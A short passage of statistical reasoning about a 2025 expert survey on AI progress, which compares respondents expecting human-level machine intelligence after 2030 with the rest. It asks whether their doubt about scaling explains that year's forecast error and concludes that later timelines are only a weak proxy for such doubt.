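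Comparing people within one survey removes the differences between years. In the survey on 2025, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast lower scores than those who expected it sooner, but were slightly more accurate. If we treat them as the sceptics in the formula, A − B would be about zero and their doubt would explain none of that year's error, however many of them there were. But expecting HLMI later is only a weak sign of doubting scaling.
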